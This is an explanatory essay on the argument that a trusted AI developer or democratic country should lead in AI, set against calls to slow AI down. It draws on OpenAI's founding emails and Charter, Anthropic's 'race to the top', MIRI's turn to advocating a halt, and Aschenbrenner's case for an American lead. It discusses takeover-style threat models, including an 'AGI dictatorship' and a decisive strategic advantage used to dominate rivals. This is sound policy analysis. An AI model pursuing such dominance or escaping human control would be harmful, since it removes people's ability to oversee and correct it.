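# The view that a chosen group should lead in AI, and its conflict with slowing AI down

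## What does it mean to say that one group should lead in AI?

Companies in the United States and China are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Many AI researchers think this could end in catastrophe. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Grace (2022) noted that the median researcher in surveys gave AI a 5 to 10 percent chance of causing human extinction. Someone who takes that danger seriously, and expects others to keep building AI anyway, has two broad options. They can help a trusted group build it first, so that careful people control the most capable systems at the start, or they can try to slow everyone down.

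Grace complained that people who feared extinction from AI had long dismissed the idea of slowing it down, though most agreed that one should not actively speed it up. They had been willing to try designing a morally perfect superintelligent machine, yet they thought it unrealistic to ask people to stop building a dangerous one.

The leadership view is that the robustly good outcome is for a chosen developer or country to be ahead in AI, so that it can carry out its own strategy. An outcome is robustly good if it is good under nearly all plausible assumptions, not only under one detailed model of how events will go.

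A frontier developer is a company or project, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains AI models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its developers intend. It matters here because a developer's good intentions are of little use if its system pursues something else.

A lead is the time the next developer would need to match the leader's current capability. According to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, China's best models score about as well across dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier. The length of a lead depends partly on what the follower can copy. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind now, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if its developers could not follow American work closely, for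 example by training models on the outputs of American ones. So a leader can lengthen its lead by working faster or by making its work harder to copy.

People who want a lead are often vague about its size. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities a group must be ahead on to lead in AI, by how much and for how long. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, reports asking people in Washington how far ahead of China would be far enough and getting no clear answer.

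### The five premises

The case for the leadership view rests on five premises.

1. Someone will build advanced AI, whatever the chosen group does.
2. The groups that might build it differ in care or in values, and the difference affects how things turn out.
3. The chosen group can get a lead and keep it.
4. It will use the lead as it has promised.
5. The gain from its doing so outweighs the cost of speeding up the whole field.

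Later sections test these premises against formal models and the record of leading developers. Some of the premises are more complicated than they look, even before those tests.

"Someone will build it" can mean that somebody will do so eventually, or about as soon as the chosen group would have. The leadership view depends on something close to the second claim. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, relies on it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) when he writes that not building the technology either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Grace quotes a much gloomier writer, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who guessed that if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later. Grace points out that even that delay would give safety researchers another year of work, and that politics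 and public opinion can shift a good deal in that time. She also doubts that people always develop valuable technologies as soon as they can, and lists human cloning, geoengineering and nuclear energy among those pursued far more slowly than they could have been.

It matters a great deal which group builds advanced AI first if alignment is a problem that careful developers can solve and careless ones will not. If nobody is close to solving it, Grace argues, the sentiments of the people who switch the AI on matter very little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes a related point about Anthropic: its strategy only makes sense if excellent operations and moderate caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Whether they can depends on how hard the technical problem is, which the character of the people in charge does not settle.

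The last premise is a comparison, and it helps to write it down. Suppose that backing the chosen group raises its chance of leading by Δp, and that it would use a lead as promised with probability q. Suppose too that a lead used in that way lowers the chance of catastrophe by D, compared with a lead in other hands, while the extra speed of the whole field raises the chance of catastrophe by C. If a broken promise leaves the world no better and no worse off than a rival's lead would, then backing the group reduces risk only when

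Δp × q × D > C.

With made-up values of 0.2 for Δp, 0.7 for q and 10 percentage points for D, the gain is 1.4 percentage points, and a general speed-up that added 2 points of risk would outweigh it. The left side is a product, so the backers have to be right about several things at once, whereas the field speeds up even if the group breaks its promise. The calculation also depends on the assumption that somebody else would otherwise have built the technology just as soon. If nobody would have, D compares the chosen group with the wrong alternative.

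In November 2026, Amodei (2026) acknowledged this drawback in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that a leading company can pull others upward with more force, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz takes this as an admission that Anthropic is racing, which induces other companies to race too, and he thinks the benefit doesn't justify this because the safety standard that Anthropic sets is far too low. In the same month, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a group's claim that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier. Even if the claim is right, it concerns only Anthropic's speed, whereas C depends on how much faster everyone else goes as a result, which is much harder to measure.

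### Three claims that sound alike

Arguments about AI companies often conflate three claims: "we should be at the frontier", "we should be ahead" and "only we can be trusted with this". People who think that only they can be trusted will also want to be ahead, and nobody can be ahead without being at the frontier. But people can want to be at the frontier without wanting to be ahead, and can want to be ahead without thinking that only they can be trusted.

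A dispute between two chief executives shows how the confusion arises. Fortune (2025) reported that in June 2025 Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said Amodei "believes that AI is so scary that only they should do it". In a statement that Fortune (2025) printed that August, Anthropic replied that Amodei had never claimed that only Anthropic could build safe and powerful AI, and that he had argued for a transparency standard covering every developer, including Anthropic. Wccftech quoted Amodei as denying that he had said anything like the idea that "this company should be the only one to build the technology".

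Amodei does defend being at the frontier. His argument is the race to the top, Anthropic's name for competition in which one company's safety practices push others to match them. One mechanism is recruitment. Amodei says that when new employees chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was why, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his reply to the critic Nathan Calvin, in which he wrote that such forces are "hugely more effective if the company practicing them is at the frontier". A company could be second or third and still be at the frontier in this sense, and Amodei grants that the race to the top works to some extent even for a company that is behind.

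Others interpret Anthropic as making the stronger claim that it should be ahead. The Week's *Anthropic* quotes the journalist Jasmine Sun, who wrote that Amodei seems convinced that human survival depends on his company building superintelligence before less responsible competitors do. Amodei, however, has written that the race to the top does not mean hurrying to finish a safe system before somebody else finishes an unsafe one. But Sun's reading has some basis, since Calvin's list of complaints included a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei conceded that the company could have handled that episode better.

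The leadership view is the claim that the chosen group should be ahead in AI. It requires only that the group be better than whoever would otherwise lead, so a company can hold it without claiming to be uniquely trustworthy. Anthropic showed in its answer to Huang that it had never made that claim, but this leaves open whether it holds the leadership view.

### What counts as slowing down

Grace counts three things as slowing down AI. The first is slower AI progress in general, as would happen if funding for the field declined. The second is a shift of effort away from the work that leads most directly to danger, for example if concern about very large models moved people and money to other projects. The third is halting whole categories of work until researchers can be strongly confident that they are safe, which might mean never building some systems. The list therefore includes both measures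 meant to slow AI and safety requirements that slow it only as a side effect.

These categories describe what changes but not who slows down. Who slows down matters more to anyone who cares which group is ahead, so three further terms are useful.

A general slowdown affects all developers about equally and leaves their order unchanged. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the Team Human campaign's demand for an international agreement to slow down AI. This agreement would produce a general slowdown if every country with a frontier developer joined and complied.

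In a one-sided slowdown, one developer or country slows down while its rivals continue. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, announced one in November 2026. Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to the post reproduced in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

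A rivals-only slowdown holds back competitors and leaves the chosen group free to continue. American export controls on advanced chips are the standard example. Anthropic supports them and told Fortune that they "help secure America's lead".

To a first approximation, the effect of a slowdown on a lead depends on who slows down. If a leader is six months ahead, a general slowdown leaves it six months ahead in capability, though everyone reaches each stage later. If only the leader loses two months, its lead falls to four months, and if only its rivals do, its lead grows to eight. Amodei reasons this way in a passage that Qian quotes, where he writes that Chinese projects will pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than their lead.

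The arithmetic assumes that rivals keep their speed, which the article in ChinaTalk disputes. Chinese developers learn from new American models as they come out, so a slowdown by American companies alone can slow Chinese companies too. If following closely gains the Chinese companies about six months of progress, and American companies hold their models back for an extra six months, the Chinese companies lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap may hardly change. Limiting American companies' computing power would shrink the lead more, though the article estimates that it probably wouldn't eliminate it.

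The same measure can also be either a general or a one-sided slowdown, depending on who counts as a rival. Amodei has proposed a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before American companies may use a powerful new model to develop its successors. This would be a general slowdown among those companies, but a one-sided one between the United States and China unless China adopted something similar. He calls the aim pacing, which means slowing capability gains enough for safety work to keep up, without halting development. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

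Grace's list of ways to slow AI down includes using trade policy to cut the supply of computing power and having laboratories publish less research that helps others. Either could be used to slow only rivals, so two people can both say they favor slowing AI down and still disagree about every actual proposal.

### "Robustly good" and "best in expectation"

The word "robustly" comes from a passage in Grace's essay on robust priors. A prior is the belief someone starts with before looking closely at a case. Grace writes that some actions are robustly good in the world, while others are "good on highly specific inside-view models and terrible if those models are wrong". An inside-view model is a detailed account of how one particular situation works, rather than a judgment based on how similar situations have usually gone. She also uses the term "galaxy-brained" for a plan whose reasoning is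 so elaborate that a single mistake can make it disastrous. She thinks that slowing the development of dangerous technology looks robustly good, and that furthering an arms race between superpowers looks more like a galaxy-brained plan.

She advises people to stay closer to robustly good actions the less thought they have put into a plan. For example, if you have only just thought of taking out a large loan to buy a fancy car, you should probably drop the idea, because it is usually a poor choice. After a month's thought, you might have good grounds to believe that yours is the rare case where it is a good one. So she leaves room for a well-examined plan to race, but she objects that people had adopted one straight away and then stopped thinking.

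An action can be robustly good without being best in expectation, that is, without having the highest average result when possible futures are weighted by their probability. The table gives invented values for two actions in three futures, where zero is the outcome if nobody takes either action.

| Action | The chosen group leads and keeps its promises | The chosen group pushes hard, but rivals stay level | The chosen group leads, but cannot solve alignment in time |
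|---|---|---|---|
| Help the chosen group get ahead | +10 | −2 | −8 |
| General slowdown | +2 | +2 | +3 |

The slowdown is robustly good, since every value in its row is above zero. Helping the chosen group is not, but it can still have the higher expected value. If the three futures have probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 percent, helping the group has an expected value of 5.8 and the slowdown 2.1. If the probabilities are 40, 30 and 30 percent, helping the group has an expected value of 1.0 and the slowdown 2.3. Which option is better depends on how likely one thinks the future in the first column is, where the premises about keeping a lead and keeping promises both come true.

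Someone who backs a chosen group because the odds look favorable is making the expected-value argument. The leadership view makes a stronger claim, and its defenders have to dispute the negative numbers. They might say that a careful company improves its rivals' practices even when it doesn't get far ahead of them, or that it is always better for the careful group to be ahead, given that somebody will be. But the second reply is about an outcome, while the row in the table is about an action. Someone can prefer that the careful group be ahead in every future and still think that pushing it there does more harm than good.

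The row for the slowdown can also be disputed. Amodei thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers of later ones. He compares it to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Grace herself lists further doubts. Fast progress now might make later progress smoother and make it harder for one party to get far ahead, and if developers can only slow down by a limited amount, it may be better to save that for later. She also cites an older argument by Nick Beckstead that getting advanced AI sooner would shorten the time the world is exposed to other global catastrophes. She does not think any of these considerations is decisive. Her game models also leave her unsure, because whether they favor speeding up or slowing down depends on the assumptions. Overall, she tentatively supports slowing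 AI in the near term.

The most common objection to slowing down is that careful developers will stop while reckless ones carry on. This objection applies to a one-sided slowdown but not to a general one, which by definition leaves the order of developers unchanged. It is still a fair reason to doubt that a general slowdown can be arranged. Grace's passage does not distinguish between the two kinds of slowdown. The claim that slowing down is robustly good is much easier to defend for a general slowdown, and that is the version to compare with the leadership view. The claim and the leadership view were first set directly against each other in an online comment thread.

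## Which AI developers have said that they should be ahead?

The argument for getting ahead is older than that thread, and AI developers made it to each other before any of them made a version of it publicly. Some of the clearest examples are in emails between OpenAI's founders that came out through Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. In public, developers have mostly made the weaker claim that they need to be at the frontier, so it matters whether a claim comes from a private email, a published statement or a critic.

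### DeepMind and the fear of DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Their declared aim was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. That aim gives no reason why DeepMind should get there before anyone else, though people who hold it will probably hope to get there early. The founders could have given a reason based on safety. Legg said in a 2011 interview that he regarded AI as the greatest risk to humanity this century, and someone who believes that might well conclude that a careful company should go first.

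The talk of DeepMind winning came from Musk, a rival. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes a February 2016 email in which he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In another email from the same week, which OpenAI has published, he guessed that DeepMind's chance of success would probably pass 10 percent within two or three years.

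Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016* also attributes to Musk the fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can do). According to Transformer, however, those words come from Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two of OpenAI's other founders, who were describing Musk's worry back to him and said they shared it. These are a competitor's fears and poor evidence of what Hassabis wanted, but they were a large part of why OpenAI was founded.

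### "Someone other than Google"

On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to Musk that he thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". Altman stated the first two premises of the leadership view, that someone will build advanced AI and that it matters who does, without arguing for either.

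A month later he proposed a mission for the new laboratory, "to create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment". He thought a future in which many people shared the power of AI looked safest. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world, and a board of five would decide what that meant in unclear cases. Musk agreed to all of it. This is the leadership view in full, since the group was to build general AI first so that it could carry out its own strategy of spreading the technology.

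The founders also had an argument against OpenAI taking the lead. In March 2016 Brockman suggested, in draft answers for a fact checker at Wired, that many AI agents with similar capabilities could keep any one bad actor in check. If he was right, the world would be safest when nobody was far ahead, and OpenAI would only have to help everyone keep up.

Sutskever had already seen a difficulty with this in January 2016. If AI improves very suddenly and a safe system is harder to build than an unsafe one, he reasoned, a laboratory that publishes everything makes it easier for an unscrupulous group with a lot of computing power to build an unsafe one. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. But withholding work from such groups helps only if they don't already have something equivalent, so this plan again gives a developer a reason to be ahead.

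In 2017 the founders had the same worry about one another. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* describes a struggle over who would run OpenAI, during which Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk that the proposed structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They pointed out that OpenAI existed partly to prevent a dictatorship under Hassabis, so it made little sense to create a structure that would let Musk become a dictator. They also admitted that they had not thought seriously about what success would mean, because doing so had seemed hubristic.

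Two years after Altman proposed building the first general AI, the people working on it could not agree on which of them should control it. Anyone who wants a chosen group to be ahead faces the same problem, because choosing a company does not settle who will control it.

### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI's Charter, a short statement of principles published in 2018, is much more modest than the emails. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI said it would try to build safe AGI itself, but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others do so.

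In the best-known part of the Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project shared OpenAI's values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. OpenAI was concerned that the last stage of AGI development could become a race that left no time for safety precautions. The company would work out the details case by case, but said a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

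A careful rival might reach that point while OpenAI is some months behind and a careless company is close behind them both. If OpenAI kept competing, the two careful projects would push each other to hurry. If it kept its promise, the rival would lose its nearest competitor and gain OpenAI's staff and computers, so its lead over the careless company would grow. The rival could then give up some of that lead by slowing down to do safety work.

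Although the promise is modest, it fits the leadership view fairly well. It is still consistent with the idea that a careful group should be ahead, and drops only the assumption that the group must be OpenAI. But OpenAI itself would have had to conclude that a competitor was both closer to success and trustworthy, and companies do not often judge their competitors so favorably. The promise also gave OpenAI no reason to step aside for a rival it considered careless.

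Until that happened, OpenAI meant to stay near the front. It argued in the same Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough to address AGI's effects on society. But it promised to try to lead only in areas directly aligned with its mission and expertise.

OpenAI kept citing the promise for some years. In its 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, the company listed the promise and a cap on shareholders' returns as evidence that its structure gave it the right incentives. It also argued there that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models, which is Anthropic's main argument for being at the frontier.

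OpenAI's promise to let others win is missing from the principles it issued in April 2026 (Euronews, 2026). A couple of months earlier, Gioino (2026) found in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that the company's mission statement lost the word "safely" when OpenAI restructured as a for-profit business. Dropping the promise does not amount to claiming that OpenAI should win, and Altman has said something close to the opposite. Euronews quotes a blog post in which he compared AGI to a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things. His remedy was to share the technology widely and "for no one to have the ring".

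Altman also wanted widely shared power in 2015, but at that time he thought the way to get it was for his own group to build general AI first. Someone still has to build the technology before anyone can share it, and in his remark about the ring, Altman doesn't say whether it matters who builds it.

### Anthropic's case for building what it fears

Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is the fullest early account of why people who feared advanced AI would start a company to build it. Some of the founders had led the team that trained GPT-3, an early large language model, and had shown that models improve predictably when trained with more computing power. The founders therefore expected rapid progress to continue. They added that they might prefer the transition to advanced AI to happen "over centuries rather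 than years or decades", but that they had to prepare for what they expected rather than what they hoped for.

Anthropic then argued that nobody knew how to make very powerful systems behave well, and that researchers would have to find out by experiment. It gave several reasons why the experiments needed large models. The most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods, such as having one AI model debate another in front of a judge, work only with capable models. Researchers also need to see how a method's effects change as models grow. If large models are very dangerous, the only convincing evidence would probably come from using them.

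Anthropic argued that safety researchers had to develop models themselves rather than study other companies' models with only the access that ordinary customers get. Researchers need much more access than that to study a model's internal workings or change its training.

This is a good argument for staying near the frontier, but a much weaker one for being ahead. Anthropic's stated fear was that the most safety-conscious researchers would end up working on systems "far behind the frontier", and a company a few months behind can still do nearly all of the experiments Anthropic described. The last reason does support being ahead. If a new kind of danger appears first in the most capable model, its developer can see it first, and it would be better for that developer to be looking for it and willing to tell everyone else.

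Safety researchers may also have less need now for a company of their own. Amodei's plan of September 2026 would put outside evaluators inside AI companies with much the same access as employees. They would mainly check on the companies rather than run a research program, but with that access they could do some of the work that Anthropic once thought required building its own models.

Anthropic acknowledged that its approach might speed up dangerous technology, and called this a difficult trade-off. To limit the effect, it generally did not publish research meant mainly to make models more capable. In 2022 it also held back the first version of Claude for safety research, and released it later.

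The essay also sets out three possibilities for how hard safety will be:

- In the optimistic case, existing methods are largely enough, and catastrophe is unlikely whoever leads.
- In the intermediate case, catastrophe is possible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it.
- In the pessimistic case, the problem is essentially unsolvable, and nobody should build very advanced AI.

A careful developer's lead helps most in the intermediate case. In the previous section's inequality, D, the amount by which a well-used lead lowers the chance of catastrophe, is small if everyone would be safe anyway or if nobody can make the system safe. In the pessimistic case, Anthropic planned to gather evidence of the danger and warn others. In a case nearly as bad, it thought it might be right to halt AI progress while safety research caught up. It wrote that it should assume it might be in one of these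 cases until it had enough evidence that it was not. So from early on, Anthropic's argument for building AI included a condition under which nobody should build it, including Anthropic.

The programmer and researcher Andy Matuschak found the essay unpersuasive. He noted that it hardly discusses incentives, although Anthropic's founders, funders and employees would all face strong pressure to speed up. He also found nothing in it about how Anthropic's actions would affect other laboratories, or why they would pay attention to its safety research. Anthropic's answer to this second complaint is the race to the top. That does not address the pressure to speed up, and a company that wants others to imitate it needs commercial success even more than one that only wants to run experiments.

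Some critics think that Anthropic originally promised to stay behind. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarizes one critic's claim that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors, staff and others the impression that the company would release only second-best models and would not push the frontier. According to the critic, Anthropic later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that it described as advancing the frontier. The allegation is hard to check because it is about what people understood from conversations. If it is right, Anthropic's early supporters were backing something quite different from the leadership view.

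A later description of the company, quoted by the online commenter kouteiheika, is firmer. It calls Anthropic's position "a calculated bet". The reasoning is that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused laboratories at the frontier than to leave it to others. The description appears to be Anthropic's own, since it refers readers to "our core views". It refers to laboratories in the plural, and to being at the frontier, so even here Anthropic does not claim that it must be first.

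### A company with only one product

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, about six months after he took part in a failed attempt to remove Altman. Hetzner (2024) reported that in June he announced a new company, Safe Superintelligence, with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The company describes itself as a "straight-shot" laboratory with one goal and one product, a safe AI system that is smarter than humans. It plans to advance capabilities "as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead". The founders also promised to insulate safety work from short-term commercial pressure, according to ABC News' *OpenAI founder Sutskever sets up new AI company devoted to "safe superintelligence"*.

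The founders do not mention rivals in that plan, but it makes most sense if the company builds superintelligence early. Safe Superintelligence gave up most of the influence that a company can gain by selling products along the way, through its customers, its prices and the practices it makes normal. If another developer builds an unsafe superintelligence first, a safe one that arrives later may be useless, and if the other developer's is safe, the company loses its main reason to exist. The leadership view is therefore implicit in the business model, although the founders have not said that they must win.

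A company without customers has an advantage, because it doesn't lose sales if it fails to match a competitor's release every few months. But it still needs investors and computing power, and it has promised both to go as fast as possible and to keep safety ahead. How much the second promise limits the first depends on how the company measures safety.

### The institute that gave up on a careful winner

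The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small research nonprofit and has never been a frontier developer. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, and he originally hoped that its own researchers would build a safe superintelligent machine. In a December 2017 strategy update, MIRI described a somewhat different hope, that a careful project would build a limited, aligned system before anyone else built a dangerous one, and would use it to end the period in which any careless developer could cause a catastrophe.

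Yudkowsky listed what such a project would need, including trustworthy leadership, strict secrecy about the research, strong security and a commitment to the common good. He thought that a project without these would either lose its lead through theft or copying, or use it badly. MIRI held the leadership view at that time but had no developer it was willing to choose.

MIRI changed its mind for several reasons. At the end of 2020 it reported that the main line of research it had begun in 2017 had not worked out as it hoped. Meanwhile, AI capabilities improved quickly, and MIRI's leaders came to think that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, politicians and the public were more willing to discuss extinction than MIRI had expected. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research,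 and later that year it said its objective was to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

MIRI gave up the second of the five premises. It still thought that developers differed in care, but it now expected even the careful ones to fail, so the difference would not affect the outcome. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made this claim in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI thought a halt would be difficult and was not confident that it was achievable, but it no longer saw a win by a careful developer as a realistic alternative.

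In his 2015 email, Altman thought that stopping AI was almost impossible and concluded that a better group should build it first. MIRI concluded that people should try to stop AI, however hard that was, because it had decided that a better group could not make it safe. Both arguments depend on estimates of how hard it is to stop AI and to make it safe, so someone more hopeful than MIRI about alignment need not accept MIRI's conclusion.

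### Amodei on leading and accelerating

Amodei is much more hopeful than MIRI. On November 30, 2026, he published the most detailed account that any head of a frontier developer has given of the purpose of being ahead. He begins by arguing that the risk of disaster depends on what developers do, including how they train and test their models and whether they hold one back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice, with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small.

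From this he argues that one company can make the overall risk lower than if it had never existed, by doing three things. If Anthropic develops and publishes safety techniques, he reasons, others can adopt them. If it behaves responsibly, talented people will want to work there, and other companies will have to behave as responsibly to compete for them. If it publishes detailed analyses of the risks, the public can supervise the industry better.

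That comparison is hard to test, because it requires weighing the safety practices that Anthropic spread against how much it sped up AI development, and both depend on what OpenAI, Google and others would have done without it. Amodei says that the company has several times given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Those sacrifices are evidence that the company means what it says, but they don't show how much it changed the behavior of others.

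Amodei denies that the race to the top means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI." In his account, the benefits come during the competition and do not require anyone to win it. In Altman's first proposal for OpenAI, by contrast, the benefits would come after the group had won, because only then would it have a general AI to distribute.

Amodei says there is a real tension between leading and accelerating the field. He says that Anthropic has spent six years trying to manage it and has made many mistakes, but he thinks its record supports the strategy overall. In a footnote, he concedes that the race to the top still works for a company that is behind, though less powerfully.

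Mowshowitz focused on that footnote in his reply of December 2, where he described Anthropic as running two races at once, one toward superintelligence and one toward better practices. If a company can run the second race, the "race to the top", while it is second or tied for first in the race toward superintelligence, it can get much of the benefit without leading.

The disagreement is about a smaller step than the one from having no Anthropic to having one. Let ΔB be the reduction in risk that a company gains by moving from second place to first, through its stronger pull on others, and let ΔC be the risk that the same move adds by speeding up the field. On safety grounds the company should want first place only if

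ΔB > ΔC.

Amodei's footnote suggests that ΔB is modest, since a company in second place keeps some of its influence. His October remark to Nathan Calvin was about the value of being at the frontier, and a company may lose most of its influence by falling out of the frontier group but rather little by slipping from first to second. Amodei gives no estimate of ΔC, and nobody else seems to have a good one. Mowshowitz hasn't shown that ΔC is larger either, but he has identified the quantity that Anthropic would need to argue about to defend being first.

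The recruiting mechanism, in which new employees tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic, has limits. Mowshowitz generally likes it, but worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic will praise a responsible practice whether or not they care about it, giving other companies a false idea of what attracts people. A few disappointed recruiters also may not be enough to make a rival adopt a rule that delays its models by months, which is a much greater sacrifice than copying a published technique or a reporting practice. In his September essay, Amodei himself proposed limiting the pace of progress through coordination between companies, with government support where necessary.

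He also explained there why slowing down together should appeal to a company in a strong position. A coordinated slowdown among the companies would give them time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Grech (2026) recounts in *Dario Is Right* that Altman and Musk both quickly endorsed the call for pacing. Executives who each want to be ahead can agree to a joint slowdown because it does not require any of them to fall behind.

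### What Anthropic tells other audiences

Anthropic's closest statement to an outright leadership claim is the comment about safety from second place in Calvin's list of complaints, which Mowshowitz reproduces. According to Calvin, Anthropic made the comment after several AI companies signed an accord at the White House in September 2026. Taken literally, it contradicts Amodei's footnote from two months later. Given Amodei's concession about that episode, it seems fairer to treat the footnote as his considered view.

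Calvin also listed a team to design Anthropic's own chips, deals for $500 billion of computing power and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei replied that a good fraction of what Calvin criticized followed from the company's theory of change, and described these items as ordinary business that predated his call for pacing. He may well be right, but an outsider cannot tell from a company's spending whether it wants to be at the frontier or ahead of everyone else there, because both goals require chips, computing power and fast research.

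In its October 2026 prospectus for potential shareholders, Anthropic gives a commercial reason for keeping up with its rivals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, says the core of the business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors, which then do the same. He reads the company as saying that it will lose to its rivals without this, and that it will not slow capabilities on its own. Antena 3's *Şeful Anthropic neagă orice intenţie de a vedea omenirea renunţând la liberul*, drawing on the news agency AFP, reports that Anthropic also claims in the prospectus that each version of Claude directly accelerates the development of the next.

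A prospectus is supposed to warn investors about how a business might fail, so it is not surprising that this one mentions competitors. The race to the top is an argument for staying at the frontier to influence how other companies behave, while the prospectus says that Anthropic has to stay there to survive. Both can be true, but they would conflict if safety ever required Anthropic to fall behind. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

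Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* says the prospectus suggests that Anthropic is best placed to deal with AI risk. This is the newspaper's paraphrase. In the words it quotes in support, Anthropic says only that it has a "different approach from that of a typical company". It does not say that it should be ahead of all others.

Amodei has also argued against any single company or government controlling AI. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, which is strongly critical of him, quotes him telling CBS that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company could. He was interested in some form of joint oversight by several elected governments, though he expected it to take years and would not commit to handing over his company. When he objects to authoritarian states building AI first, he is comparing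 countries and does not rank American companies.

The table sets the main statements side by side. Its last column says whether each amounts to the leadership view.

| Developer | Date | Claim | Leadership view |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 2010 | Solve intelligence, then use it to solve everything else | Attributed by a critic: Musk, in 2016, feared that it wanted to dominate |
| OpenAI | 2015 | Create the first general AI and spread its power widely | Stated outright, in Altman's private email |
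| MIRI | 2017 | A careful project should build a limited, aligned system first | Stated outright, with no developer chosen |
| OpenAI | 2018 | Stay at the cutting edge, but assist a careful project that is close to AGI | Implied, for whichever careful project is in front |
| Anthropic | 2023 | Safety research needs frontier models | Neither stated nor denied; the claim is about being at the frontier |
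| MIRI | 2024 | The major powers should shut down frontier development | Denied, after MIRI had earlier held it |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | Build one product, as fast as possible with safety ahead | Implied by the business model |
| OpenAI | 2026 | Share AGI broadly, so that no one has the "ring" | Denied as regards sole possession; Altman leaves open who should be first |
| Anthropic | Autumn 2026 | "You can't do safety from second place" | Stated outright, if Calvin's report is accurate |
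| Anthropic | November 30, 2026 | The race to the top works better for the leader, but leading accelerates the field | Denied as a race to build safe AI first; implied as a preference for leading |

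## Who makes the same argument for a country?

Amodei denies that Anthropic has to beat other American companies to safe AI, but he says that democracies have to stay ahead of China, which is the leadership view applied to a group of countries instead of a company. In a statement on the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Anthropic wrote that "we must ensure democratic societies lead in AI" and that authoritarian countries must not use AI to dominate the world militarily.

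The argument for a country starts from the same premise as the argument for a company. The physicist Max Tegmark, who opposes this reasoning, describes a camp within AI safety whose members think superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) is inevitable, so it is better for their own in-group to race to it safely. When the in-group is a company, the main fear is that a careless rival will cause an accident, but people who argue for a country also fear that a rival government could build a system that does exactly as it is told and use it to rule everyone else. Better alignment techniques don't protect anyone from that, and they might even help the government do it.

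A country also needs a different kind of lead from a company. A company needs good models and customers to influence its competitors, while a country that fears conquest needs AI to give it stronger armed forces and a larger economy.

### Aschenbrenner's two-year lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for an American lead in June 2024, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He argues that a country can fall behind in stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles and make up for it elsewhere, but that countries without superintelligence would be at the mercy of those that have it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a technological superiority large enough to dominate all rivals.

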